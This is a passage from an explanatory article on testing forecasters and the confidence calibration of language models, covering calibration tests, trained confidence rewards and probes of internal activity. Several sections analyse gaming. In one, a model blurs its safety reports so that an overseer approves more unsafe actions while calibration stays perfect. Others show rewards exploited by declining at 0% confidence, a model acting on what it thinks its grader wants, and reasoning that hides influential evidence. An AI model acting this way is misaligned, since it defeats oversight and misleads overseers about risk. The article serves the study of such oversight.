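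Olszewski and Sandroni explain the value of such a test with a contract. Suppose an expert earns 1 for delivering a theory and pays 10 if the test rejects it. If the test wrongly rejects the true theory 1% of the time, an informed expert expects to earn 0.9. If an ignorant expert can also keep the chance of failure to 1%, both sign the contract and the tester learns nothing. With the new test, the ignorant expert would almost certainly lose 9 on some sequences, and would refuse the contract if they judged it by its worst case.

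A less pessimistic expert might still sign. The authors don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail, and they are "not confidently advocating" the test. They point out that, for any finite list of processes the tester has in mind, an ignorant expert can be nearly sure of passing under all of them. A version of the test can reject a theory after finitely many outcomes, though the number may be enormous.

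An AI model would be easier to examine this way than a human expert, because an overseer can run a copy on invented histories and record its forecasts. But the theorem's guarantee still requires a fixed model and its forecasts for every possible history, so a sample of a few thousand histories would not be enough.

Another exception comes from limits on computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Fortnow and Vohra in which the outcomes spell out a large number followed by its factors. The test fails any forecaster who doesn't give the correct factors a high probability. It is quick to run, but an ignorant forecaster would need a fast way of factoring large numbers to pass it. Foster and Vohra advise suspicion when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

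Knowledge about the process can also help the tester, but it may not be enough without infinite data. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, suppose that everyone knows the order of outcomes doesn't matter, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. With any finite amount of data, an ignorant forecaster can still pass every test that an informed one would reliably pass. With infinite data, they construct a test that distinguishes the two, since the long-run frequency reveals the bias exactly. Shmaya had shown earlier that infinite data isn't enough without the knowledge about order.

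All these results treat expertise as knowing the probabilities at the start, whereas *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) treats it as the ability to find things out. Suppose the chance of an event is either 25% or 75%, and an expert can run a pilot study that points to the right figure three times in four. Under the contract, the expert receives 3.5, names the less likely outcome, and pays 8 if it occurs.

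Someone who can't run the study and thinks both outcomes equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty and an expected loss of 0.5. Running the study lowers that chance to 37.5%, for an expected gain of 0.5 before the study's cost. So if the study is cheap enough, every expert accepts the contract, while some charlatans refuse it. Other charlatans accept it, because one who feels sure that the figure is 25% expects to gain 1.5. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can make every charlatan refuse.

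### Comparing forecasters with each other

A tester can do more with two forecasters than with one. If one forecaster always says 50%, and the other gives 90% to whatever then happens, then after ten outcomes the first has given the whole sequence a probability of about 0.1%, and the second has given it 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The likelihood ratio is 357 to 1 in favour of the second forecaster.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, describe a test of this kind by Al-Najjar and Weinstein. If one forecaster knows the true process, either the test identifies that forecaster or the other one's forecasts are close to the truth. They also describe Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which groups days by the pair of forecasts made. In the alternating example, one group is the days when one forecaster says 50% and the other says 100%. It rains on all of those days,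 so the first forecaster fails and the second passes.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that a comparative test must leave some comparisons undecided if it never picks the wrong forecaster when one of the two knows the truth. The guarantees of these tests also hold only if one of the forecasters is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni show that two ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test without coordinating.

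*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) proposes paying forecasters instead of passing or failing them. Each forecaster receives a small bonus plus the amount by which their Brier score beats a rival's. Suppose an ignorant forecaster thinks the true chance of an event might be 50% or 90% and says 70%. Against a rival who knows the true chance, this forecaster loses 0.04 on average, so with a bonus below 0.04 they expect to lose money in the worst case. An informed forecaster expects to receive at least the bonus. But two ignorant forecasters who always give the same forecast collect the bonus every time. An overseer who used two copies of one model as rivals would run this risk.

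### A forecaster who wants approval

Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study a dishonest forecaster who, unlike the ignorant ones discussed so far, knows the true probabilities and has an interest in what the listener does. The listener knows nothing about the process that generates the outcomes and checks calibration on the past record. As long as the forecaster passes, the listener takes each forecast at face value and acts on it. Jain and Perchet assume that the penalty for failing is large and that the process is stable enough for its long-run frequencies to settle down.

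In this setting, the forecaster can pass with a pattern of forecasts if and only if it blurs the truthful ones, meaning that it pools cases with different true probabilities and announces the pool's average. In the paper's example, each day has an 80% chance of matching the day before, so the true chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster can pass by announcing 60% on some days and 40% on the others. Two thirds of the 60% days would have a true chance of 80% and one third a true chance of 20%, which averages 60%. Forecasts of 100% and 0% would fail, because no mixture of 80% and 20% days averages 100% or 0%.

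A forecaster may have a commercial reason to make its forecasts vague. Jain and Perchet imagine a financial platform that knows each day whether the market's chance of being in a good state is 5% or 95%. Vague forecasts keep users on the platform for longer, while precise ones build its reputation. For some weightings of these two benefits, the best policy that keeps the platform calibrated is to announce only 15% or 85%. It announces 15% when the chance is 5% and 85% when the chance is 95%, but swaps the two announcements on a randomly chosen one day in nine.

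The same method can lead an overseer to approve actions. Suppose an AI model proposes 100 actions. Half have a 90% chance of being safe, half have a 50% chance, and the model knows which are which. The overseer approves any action that the model reports as at least 70% likely to be safe. That threshold makes sense if an unsafe action does 7/3 as much harm as a safe one does good, because an action with a 70% chance of being safe then breaks even on average.

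| | Honest reports | Always 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Actions approved | 50 | 100 |
| Approved and safe | 45 | 70 |
| Approved and unsafe | 5 | 30 |
| Overseer's net gain (one safe action = 1) | 33.3 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Always saying 70% doubles the number of approvals, keeps calibration perfect, and leaves the overseer no better off than if it had approved nothing.

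An overseer can catch this by looking for a model that always reports the same number only because the base rate here reaches the threshold. If 25 actions were 90% safe and 75 were 50% safe, the base rate would be 60%, and always reporting 60% would get no approvals. The model could instead report 70% for all 25 good actions and 25 of the doubtful ones, and 50% for the rest. It would get 50 approvals, compared with 25 for accurate reports. Its reports would still rank the actions better than chance, and the overseer's net gain would again be zero. This version requires knowledge of which actions to pool.

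*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that calibration error equals the overseer's regret if it is measured with a score that reflects the overseer's own stakes. Regret is the amount the overseer could have gained by responding differently to the same reports. When every report is 70%, approving everything and approving nothing are equally good, so the regret is zero. The overseer's loss comes from the distinction that the reports left out.

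A stricter threshold recovers some of that loss. If the overseer requires 80%, the model can get only one doubtful action approved for every three good ones, and the net gain rises from 0 to about 22. At 90%, the model has nothing to gain from blurring. But at either threshold the overseer would also reject actions honestly reported at 75%, which are worth approving.

### What a scoring rule adds

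The Brier score does distinguish the two reporters. The honest one has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 on the actions at 90% and 0.25 on those at 50%, for an average of 0.17. The one who always says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the grouping loss, which arises because 70% is 20 points off in both groups.

Whether this deters the model depends on how much it gains from approvals. Suppose it gains v from each approval and loses its Brier score on each action. To win one extra approval while staying calibrated, it has to pool one doubtful action with one good one, which adds 0.04 to its expected Brier score on each. Blurring therefore benefits the model whenever v is more than 0.08. Without a calibration check, the model could leave the good actions at 90% and report the doubtful ones as 70%, which would benefit it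 whenever v is more than 0.04. In this example, the calibration check doubles the penalty for winning an undeserved approval but doesn't rule it out.

An overseer who controls all of the model's rewards could give the score more weight, and developers can build such a score into training. But the right weight depends on how strongly approval influences the model's behavior. If earlier training made the model strongly disposed to finish its tasks, the overseer may not know how large a penalty would be enough. The model's reports are calibrated either way, so the overseer couldn't tell from the record that the penalty was too small.

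### What refitting can and cannot undo

Refitting works well against plain exaggeration. Suppose the model reports 95% for the good actions and 80% for the doubtful ones, so that every action clears the threshold. A fit to known outcomes would correct these to 90% and 50%, and the overseer would again approve only the good half. The fit recovers the true rates because the model still gave the two groups different numbers.

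If the model reports 95% for every action, the fit changes every report to the base rate of 70%, and the overseer approves them all. The model doesn't need to know the base rate, because the overseer's correction supplies it. Refitting removes the benefit of exaggerating some reports more than others, but a model that optimizes for approval still has an incentive to hide differences between actions.

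Foster and Hart use "refinement" for the Brier score that remains once calibration is perfect, and they state that it is the lowest score anyone can reach by relabelling the same groups of reports. The model that always gives one number has a refinement of 0.21, so no correction based on that number alone can reach the honest reporter's 0.17. The best relabelling is the same for every proper scoring rule, so fitting with a different rule wouldn't recover the missing information.

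Refitting can come with a strong guarantee. If each outcome arrives before the next case, an overseer can replace every report with the average outcome so far among cases with the same report. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating". In the long run, the Brier score of the new reports is no worse than the original forecaster's refinement score. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, so it needs no assumption about distribution shift, but it only compares the new reports with the best single relabelling of the whole sequence. If events given a 90% chance happen at very different rates in the first and second halves, even that relabelling scores poorly.

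A forecaster can therefore be calibrated without knowing anything about the individual case. A model that always outputs 70% may have learned only the base rate, or it may be hiding information about which actions are dangerous. The record would be the same in both cases, and a guesser who adjusts to past outcomes could also produce it. More labels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, and checking calibration within groups would help only if the overseer could name the right groups, as with the lender.

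In many real cases, the risk is also smaller than the theorems suggest. To pass the test, an ignorant forecaster needs a long run of cases and has to learn the outcomes along the way. A deployed model that gets no feedback on its answers can't use that strategy, although the company that fits its confidence might be able to. None of these papers tested a language model, and Jain and Perchet's forecaster has access to the exact probabilities, which no current model has.

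An overseer also usually knows more than the tester in the theorems, who must allow for every possible process. It can test the model on some actions it already knows to be safe and others it knows to be dangerous. A model that reports a 70% chance of safety for both kinds either lacks information it should have or is withholding it, and in either case the overseer should not approve an action on the basis of that 70%. This check fails if the model can recognize the planted actions and reports honestly only on those. A second, independent forecaster avoids that weakness. If it separates the actions reported at 70% into a group that is safe 90% of the time and a group that is safe half the time, the overseer has found that the model is blurring the two groups together, without having to guess where to look.

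## A model trained to state its confidence, compared with a classifier fitted afterwards

The Brier score penalizes a forecaster for giving the same probability to cases that aren't equally likely, which a calibration test doesn't do. Developers can therefore put the score into the reward and train a model to report its own chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They also trained a model in the ordinary way and fitted separate classifiers to its answers, so learned and fitted calibration can be compared on the same questions.

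### Paying for right answers and honest confidence

The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. If an answer has chance p of being right, the expected reward is

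$$p - \left[(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when q = p, so an honest report gets the highest expected reward, which is p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 40% chance has 0.16, so the model does better by giving the answer more likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets no reward.

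The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't combine safely with a reward of 1 for being right. An honest report then earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0, while one with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A model that thinks its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

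Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this. If a model gets the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly, a small rise in its chance of being right changes its expected reward in proportion to the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at that confidence. At 20% confidence, the logarithmic reward is −0.61 for a right answer and −0.22 for a wrong one, so improving the answer lowers the expected reward. RLCR gives 0.36 and −0.04. With a proper score, this difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so a reward only needs to be at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one near 0% confidence. RLCR just meets this condition, because both rewards are 0 at 0% confidence. If the Brier score is given twice the weight, a right answer at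 0% gets −1 while a wrong one still gets 0, so the reward fails.

Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with each reward. One task used a version of HotpotQA that had some paragraphs removed. HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require facts from two paragraphs.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% |
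| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The faulty rewards lowered accuracy most, in relative terms, on hard questions, where deliberate error is most advantageous. But the double Brier score barely lowered accuracy on another mathematics set, and Damani and colleagues' own model trained with the logarithmic reward still answered 59.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

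Even a sound reward may weaken the incentive to try hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to a plain correctness reward but only 0.0075 to p². Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that penalizes overconfidence more than RLCR does and gives about half as much reward for unlikely successes. It passes their test, but accuracy on DeepMath was 13 to 20 percentage points lower than with training on correctness alone. A plausible cause is that the reward rises so little as the model improves on hard questions, though they did not isolate this effect.

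### Separate classifiers on the same questions

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence removed. The version trained only on correctness stated between 85% and 100% confidence on almost every question. Its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, so rescaling those confidence levels can do little more than replace them with the base rate.

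They therefore fitted a stronger calibrator, a second 7-billion-parameter model that read each question with the answering model's solution and learned to predict whether the answer was right. This is still fitted calibration because the answering model stays unchanged, but unlike a temperature, it can change how the answers are ranked by confidence. They trained one such classifier with log loss and another with squared error. They also trained a linear probe on the answering model's last layer.

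| | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, log-loss classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary training, squared-error classifier | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary training, probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

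RLCR was about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary model on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%), but more accurate on average across the other datasets (56.2% against 53.9%). Most of the calibration benefit came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing an analysis.

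RLCR's calibration got much worse on the six other datasets, and its advantage in average ECE over the log-loss classifier shrank to 0.03. That advantage comes entirely from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where RLCR's ECE was 0.34 and the classifier's was 0.64. On the remaining five datasets, the classifier averaged about 0.16 and RLCR about 0.18. RLCR's advantage in ranking is much more consistent, since its AUROC was higher than the log-loss classifier's on all six datasets.

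RLCR's errors look like those of a correction carried over from another task. It got 12% of the SimpleQA questions right, and its ECE of 0.34 implies an average confidence of roughly 46%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, it got 91% right with an average confidence of roughly 61%. Its accuracy was 79 points higher on CommonsenseQA than on SimpleQA, but its average confidence was only about 15 points higher.

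An overseer with target labels could have ignored the model's confidence and reported each dataset's success rate as the confidence for every answer in it. This would have given a better average Brier score than RLCR, 0.17 compared with 0.21. But the overseer couldn't use a single rate per dataset to tell which answers are wrong, as they can with RLCR's confidence. Refitting RLCR's stated confidence on target labels is the obvious way to combine the two, but Damani and colleagues did not test it.

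RLCR's lead in ranking was also smaller after training on mathematics. On mathematics itself, the separate classifiers ranked answers better than RLCR (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), with the same ECE of 0.10. On other subjects, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.25, compared with 0.57 and 0.27 for the better classifier.

A variant that first imitated a stronger model's analyses of uncertainty did best on both measures, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training. It often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line of instructions raised accuracy to 49.8% but made calibration slightly worse, with ECE rising from 0.18 to 0.21.

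### What later methods keep after a change of task

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with a different fitted estimator, training on mathematics and testing on science, general reasoning and factual questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the estimator ranked mathematics answers much better than RLCR did (0.72 against 0.58), but on the other subjects both were close to guessing (0.51 and 0.54). With the newer Qwen3-8B, the estimator was better on mathematics (0.83 against 0.76) but worse on the other subjects (0.57 against 0.66). A separate classifier evidently learns a good deal that holds only for the task it was fitted on.

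The paper's own method, RL-ARC, makes the model state a second confidence in its reasoning. The reward falls with the squared difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered ECE on the other subjects to 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR and 0.24 for the estimator. It also recovered most of the accuracy RLCR had lost on mathematics, reaching 56.5%, compared with 54.8% for RLCR and 56.9% for ordinary training.

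The combined reward is no longer proper, however. If both extra terms have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. Understating confidence improves calibration wherever a model would otherwise be overconfident, so it might explain part of the gain. It can't explain all of it, because using only the penalty for wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.15, and under that reward a model still does best by stating its true confidence.

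*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for the first number is 75% in every attempt, while the target for the second is 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. Using 75% for the second number too would be a mistake, because right and wrong attempts would then have the same target. When the researchers swapped the two targets, calibration error rose on every unfamiliar dataset at both model sizes.

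They trained on mathematics and rebuilt RLCR under the same conditions. For their 30-billion-parameter model, the ECE of the final stated confidence was:

| | Ordinary training | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (training task) | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

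Accuracy on GPQA was 60% after ordinary training, 43% with RLCR and 58% with CALIBER, so the loss of accuracy from training for calibration depends heavily on the method. The mathematics results look slightly better than they should for every method, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report. On SimpleQA the model was right only 5% of the time, and no method brought its stated confidence close to that figure. The study did not include a classifier fitted after training.

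Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared temperature scaling with their own method, CALM, in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. CALM trains a model on labelled answers while adjusting a scale and a shift for every piece of text in its vocabulary. It chooses the adjustments that spread the model's probabilities most widely on held-out questions, which don't need labels. They applied both methods to general question-and-answer data, then tested them on multiple-choice exam questions. They also fitted a temperature directly on exam questions.

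| | Uncorrected ECE | Temperature from general data | CALM from general data | Temperature from exam data | Accuracy before and after CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 66.8% → 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 44.7% → 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 59.7% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 59.8% → 51.6% |

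When the data changed, CALM calibrated three of the four models better than a transferred temperature did. The transferred temperature left two models worse calibrated than no correction. But a temperature fitted on exam questions beat CALM on all four and did not reduce accuracy, so an overseer who can get target labels has little reason to retrain the model. Jin and colleagues warn that the results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between training runs. Because CALM pushes models towards spread-out probabilities, it suits overconfident models and would probably harm underconfident ones.

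### When a refit has nothing left to correct

Learned and fitted calibration are more closely related than these comparisons suggest. Blasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its confidence would much lower its loss under a proper score. They call the possible reduction the post-processing gap and show that it bounds a smoothed version of calibration error from above and below. For log loss, these adjustments add between −4 and 4 to the log-odds, and the amount added may change no faster than the log-odds themselves. They include moderate temperature and Platt fits.

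A cruder version is easy to derive for the Brier score. The best relabelling of a model's confidences lowers the score by the average squared gap between confidence and success rate. The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, and squaring a gap between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so

$$\text{ECE}^2 \;\le\; \text{possible reduction in Brier score} \;\le\; \text{ECE}$$

In the earlier ten-answer example, the ECE was 0.25 and the best relabelling lowered the Brier score by 0.085, which is between 0.0625 and 0.25.

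Damani and colleagues' ordinary model had a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA. If it had stated its overall success rate, 63%, as its confidence on every question, it would have scored 0.23. Ordinary training didn't produce this improvement because its reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence. RLCR's reward does, and it calibrated the model well enough (an ECE of 0.03) that a refit could lower the Brier score by no more than about 0.03.

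The theorem applies only to the data on which one measures the loss. On SimpleQA, RLCR's ECE of 0.34 means that refitting its confidence on that dataset would lower its Brier score by at least 0.11. The theorem also doesn't cover ranking, since always reporting the base rate satisfies it perfectly. Unlike rescaling, training can teach a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and RLCR's most durable advantage was in this ability.

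Nakkiran, who helped prove the theorem, later worked with other colleagues to extend the idea to the meaning of a language model's answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. To measure confidence about meaning, they sample 50 answers to a question, group those that mean the same, and use the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence.

The researchers prove that a model is calibrated about meanings exactly when it could not lower its log loss by making every phrasing of its most likely answer more or less probable. The size and direction of this change can depend on the answer's total probability across all its phrasings.

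A language model writes one piece of text at a time, so it can make such a change only if it can tell, before its first word, how likely it is to end up giving a Paris-type answer. If it can, ordinary pretraining should already have made the improvement, and the model should be calibrated about meaning without further training. The researchers have only partial proofs for this part of the argument, but they tested it by training small add-ons for base Qwen models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers to school mathematics problems would be distributed. The models whose add-ons learned this easily were also the well-calibrated ones.

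This explains why step-by-step reasoning can disrupt a base model's calibration. The model can't predict an answer it hasn't worked out yet. An overseer could run the same test without knowing any right answers, but the theory covers only questions like those in the pretraining data.

### Whether a trained report is harder to game

A fitted correction computes the confidence score outside the model, whereas RLCR trains the model to write the score itself. Training changes that score in whatever way raises the reward, so it can be only as reliable as the process that marks answers right or wrong.

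Suppose a model can give a sound answer that an automatic checker accepts 60% of the time, or a flawed one that the checker accepts 90% of the time. Under plain correctness training, the flawed answer earns 0.30 more reward on average. Under RLCR, the gap grows to 0.45 (0.81 versus 0.36), and the model also learns to state 90% confidence in the flawed answer. Using a judge's fitted score as a reward has the same weakness, but under RLCR the high stated confidence also gives the overseer less reason to check.

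A milder form of the problem already exists in the HotpotQA tests, which counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference text exactly. One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. Its training had rewarded it for predicting whether its answer would match the reference text, which can differ from whether the answer is true.

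The clearest gaming in these studies came from faulty rewards. Damani and colleagues gave a model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next one. The model could also decline by giving an invalid answer. When trained with the logarithmic reward, it nearly always declined and stated 0% confidence. Its ECE, Brier score and accuracy were all zero. Some of Tan and colleagues' models likewise learned to answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence. An overseer who looked only at the calibration figures would have seen an excellent result, so the overseer also has to check accuracy, separately for hard questions.

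The answering model isn't trained against a separate classifier, so training doesn't push it towards wrong answers that the classifier scores highly, unless a developer later uses the classifier as a reward. The overseer can also replace or refit the classifier without changing the model. ECE doesn't measure these advantages, but the overseer has to weigh them against RLCR's better ranking on unfamiliar tasks.

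The model's confidence reports are also no longer scored once training ends. The late version of o3 kept or broke its promises depending on what it believed its grader wanted. It might treat confidence reports the same way, stating honest numbers only when it expected someone to score them. None of the studies of learned calibration tested for this. Further training towards other goals, such as getting outputs approved, could also gradually weaken the model's calibration.

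An overseer can check without labels whether a model's average confidences in its different answers to one question add up to more than 100%, as with forecasts of several possible outcomes. RLCR's totals stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar tasks they exceeded 100%, but by much less than the ordinary model's.

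## A forecasting model whose internal activity is better calibrated than its stated confidence

While working out an answer, a model computes thousands of internal numbers, and some of them may track its chance of being right more closely than its stated confidence does. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using a model trained to forecast events in the news. They trained a probe to read the model's internal activity, and the probe's calibration error was less than half that of the model's stated confidence.

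### How researchers train a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every piece of text as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Researchers train a probe for correctness in four steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and save the numbers from one layer.
2. Mark each of the model's answers right or wrong.
3. Fit a formula that turns the saved numbers into a probability of being right, usually by minimizing log loss.
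4. Test the formula on new questions.

The simplest formula is linear. It multiplies each saved number h by its own weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and treats the total as log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds of being right} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

Platt scaling uses the same formula with only one input, the log-odds of the original confidence. A probe's extra inputs let it give different probabilities to answers with the same stated confidence. Suppose a model states 90% for two answers, and its saved activity is two numbers, 2 and 1 for the first answer and 0.5 and 2 for the second. With weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.4, the log-odds are 0.7 and −1.0, so the probe gives the answers 67% and 27%. Any rescaling of the stated confidence would give both answers the same probability.

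Because of its extra inputs, a probe needs far more labels than a two-number fit and can learn chance patterns in those labels. It also requires access to the model's internals.

### Better numbers but the same ranking

Sarfati and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, and Eternis, which built the forecaster. The forecaster is an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a question, usually with five news articles, reasons in writing, then gives a short answer and the probability that the answer is right. Its instructions describe a reward equal to the RLCR reward minus 1, under which honest reports score best. Even so, its stated probability averaged about 50%, while its answers were right about 37% of the time.

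The researchers trained probes on about 52,000 questions, using another language model to mark the answers. They then tested the probes on ten answers to each of 302 new questions, and on questions from two news outlets.

| Calibration error (ECE) | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same source | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports questions | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera questions | 0.140 | 0.178 |

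On the first set, the probe and the stated confidence ranked answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe's advantage there was therefore that its probabilities were closer to the actual accuracy, which rescaling the stated confidence might also have achieved. Answers stated at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% were right 44% of the time. Temperature scaling couldn't correct the second figure, because it can't move 75% below 50%. A Platt fit that matched both figures would also cut a stated 40% to 21%, although the model was already nearly calibrated below 50%. Isotonic regression could lower the high values without changing the low ones, so it would probably have closed most of the gap. The researchers did not report a rescaled version of the forecaster's stated confidence.

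The probe's results may also be slightly overstated, because Sarfati and colleagues tried 36 layers, three designs and seven reading positions, and seem to have picked the best combination by its results on the same 302 questions. One of the designs ranked answers well but was persistently overconfident, so reading a model's internals doesn't guarantee calibration.

Rescaling explains the results less fully for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The researchers used separate validation questions to choose the probes for these models.

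| | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, probe and stated | 0.054 and 0.287 | 0.102 and 0.255 |
| AUROC, probe and stated | 0.768 and 0.669 | 0.783 and 0.691 |
| Responses left after leakage control | 423 of 2,960 | 1,747 of 2,960 |
| Probe's AUROC gain after the control | 0.055 (−0.006 to 0.111) | 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149) |

Here the probe also ranked answers better, which no increasing map of the stated confidence could do. But GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer while reasoning, so the probe might have detected the draft instead of an unexpressed estimate. Without the responses that contained drafts, the gain in ranking was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Few responses remained, so the interval is wide and the gain may still be real.

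For GLM-4.5-Air, the gain stayed significant after the researchers removed responses that had stated a probability during the reasoning. They did not remove drafted answers, so this control was less strict than the one for GLM-4.7-Flash.

### News articles that moved the forecast but not the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the forecaster's written reasoning shows which evidence it used. For 354 questions, they removed one news article at a time and compared the average of three forecasts made without that article with the average of three made with every article. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed beyond the usual variation between runs.

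Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between ordinary runs. In these 107 cases, the probe's estimate still shifted by 6.5 points on average, and it moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time.

Suppose a model forecasts 80% with a particular article in its input and 65% without it, but its stated reasoning is the same in both cases. An auditor who sees only a corrected figure of 70% cannot tell that the forecast depended on the article or that the reasoning omits this.

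The 23% may be too high. An average of three forecasts can move by more than five points by chance, and in such cases the reasoning has left no influence out. The probe would probably follow the same chance variation, since it reads the model's activity while the model writes those responses. Overlap in wording is also a crude measure, because changing one sentence in a long argument hardly affects it.

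The paper calls the probe a "lie detector", which overstates the evidence, because an article can influence a forecast without the model concealing anything. An auditor who can remove articles also doesn't need a probe to see the forecast change.

When the researchers instead added a misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model adopted and cited the false evidence in 81% of cases and adopted it without mention in only 2.5%. Its reasoning was therefore fairly open about the planted evidence, though the model judged that evidence poorly.

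The forecast may also be determined before the reasoning begins, in which case the reasoning wouldn't explain it. When a larger version of the forecaster was made to answer without reasoning, it gave the same answer as with reasoning on 67% of the test questions. Its confidence with and without reasoning was also closely correlated (rank correlation 0.90).

### Stated confidence in other models

Other studies found that a model's stated confidence can be almost unrelated to its accuracy. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, on degraded pictures of food. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but its stated confidence still averaged 87%.

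The probabilities the model assigned to its answer text were much more informative in most conditions, with AUROCs usually above 0.9. Some of those AUROCs are based on very few errors, since the model made only one mistake on 100 clean pictures. In severe low light, these probabilities also failed, with an AUROC of 0.62 and an interval that included chance.

On clean pictures, Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.50, which turns a stated confidence of 87% into about 98%. This suited the clean pictures but raised the calibration error in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756.

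Stated confidence also depends on how the overseer asks for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, to pick one of five verbal labels, and to choose between answering and passing. The rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The number was 90 or more in 87% of cases, but the models still passed on 27% of those questions. A correction fitted to one format could therefore fail on another, even with the same model and questions.

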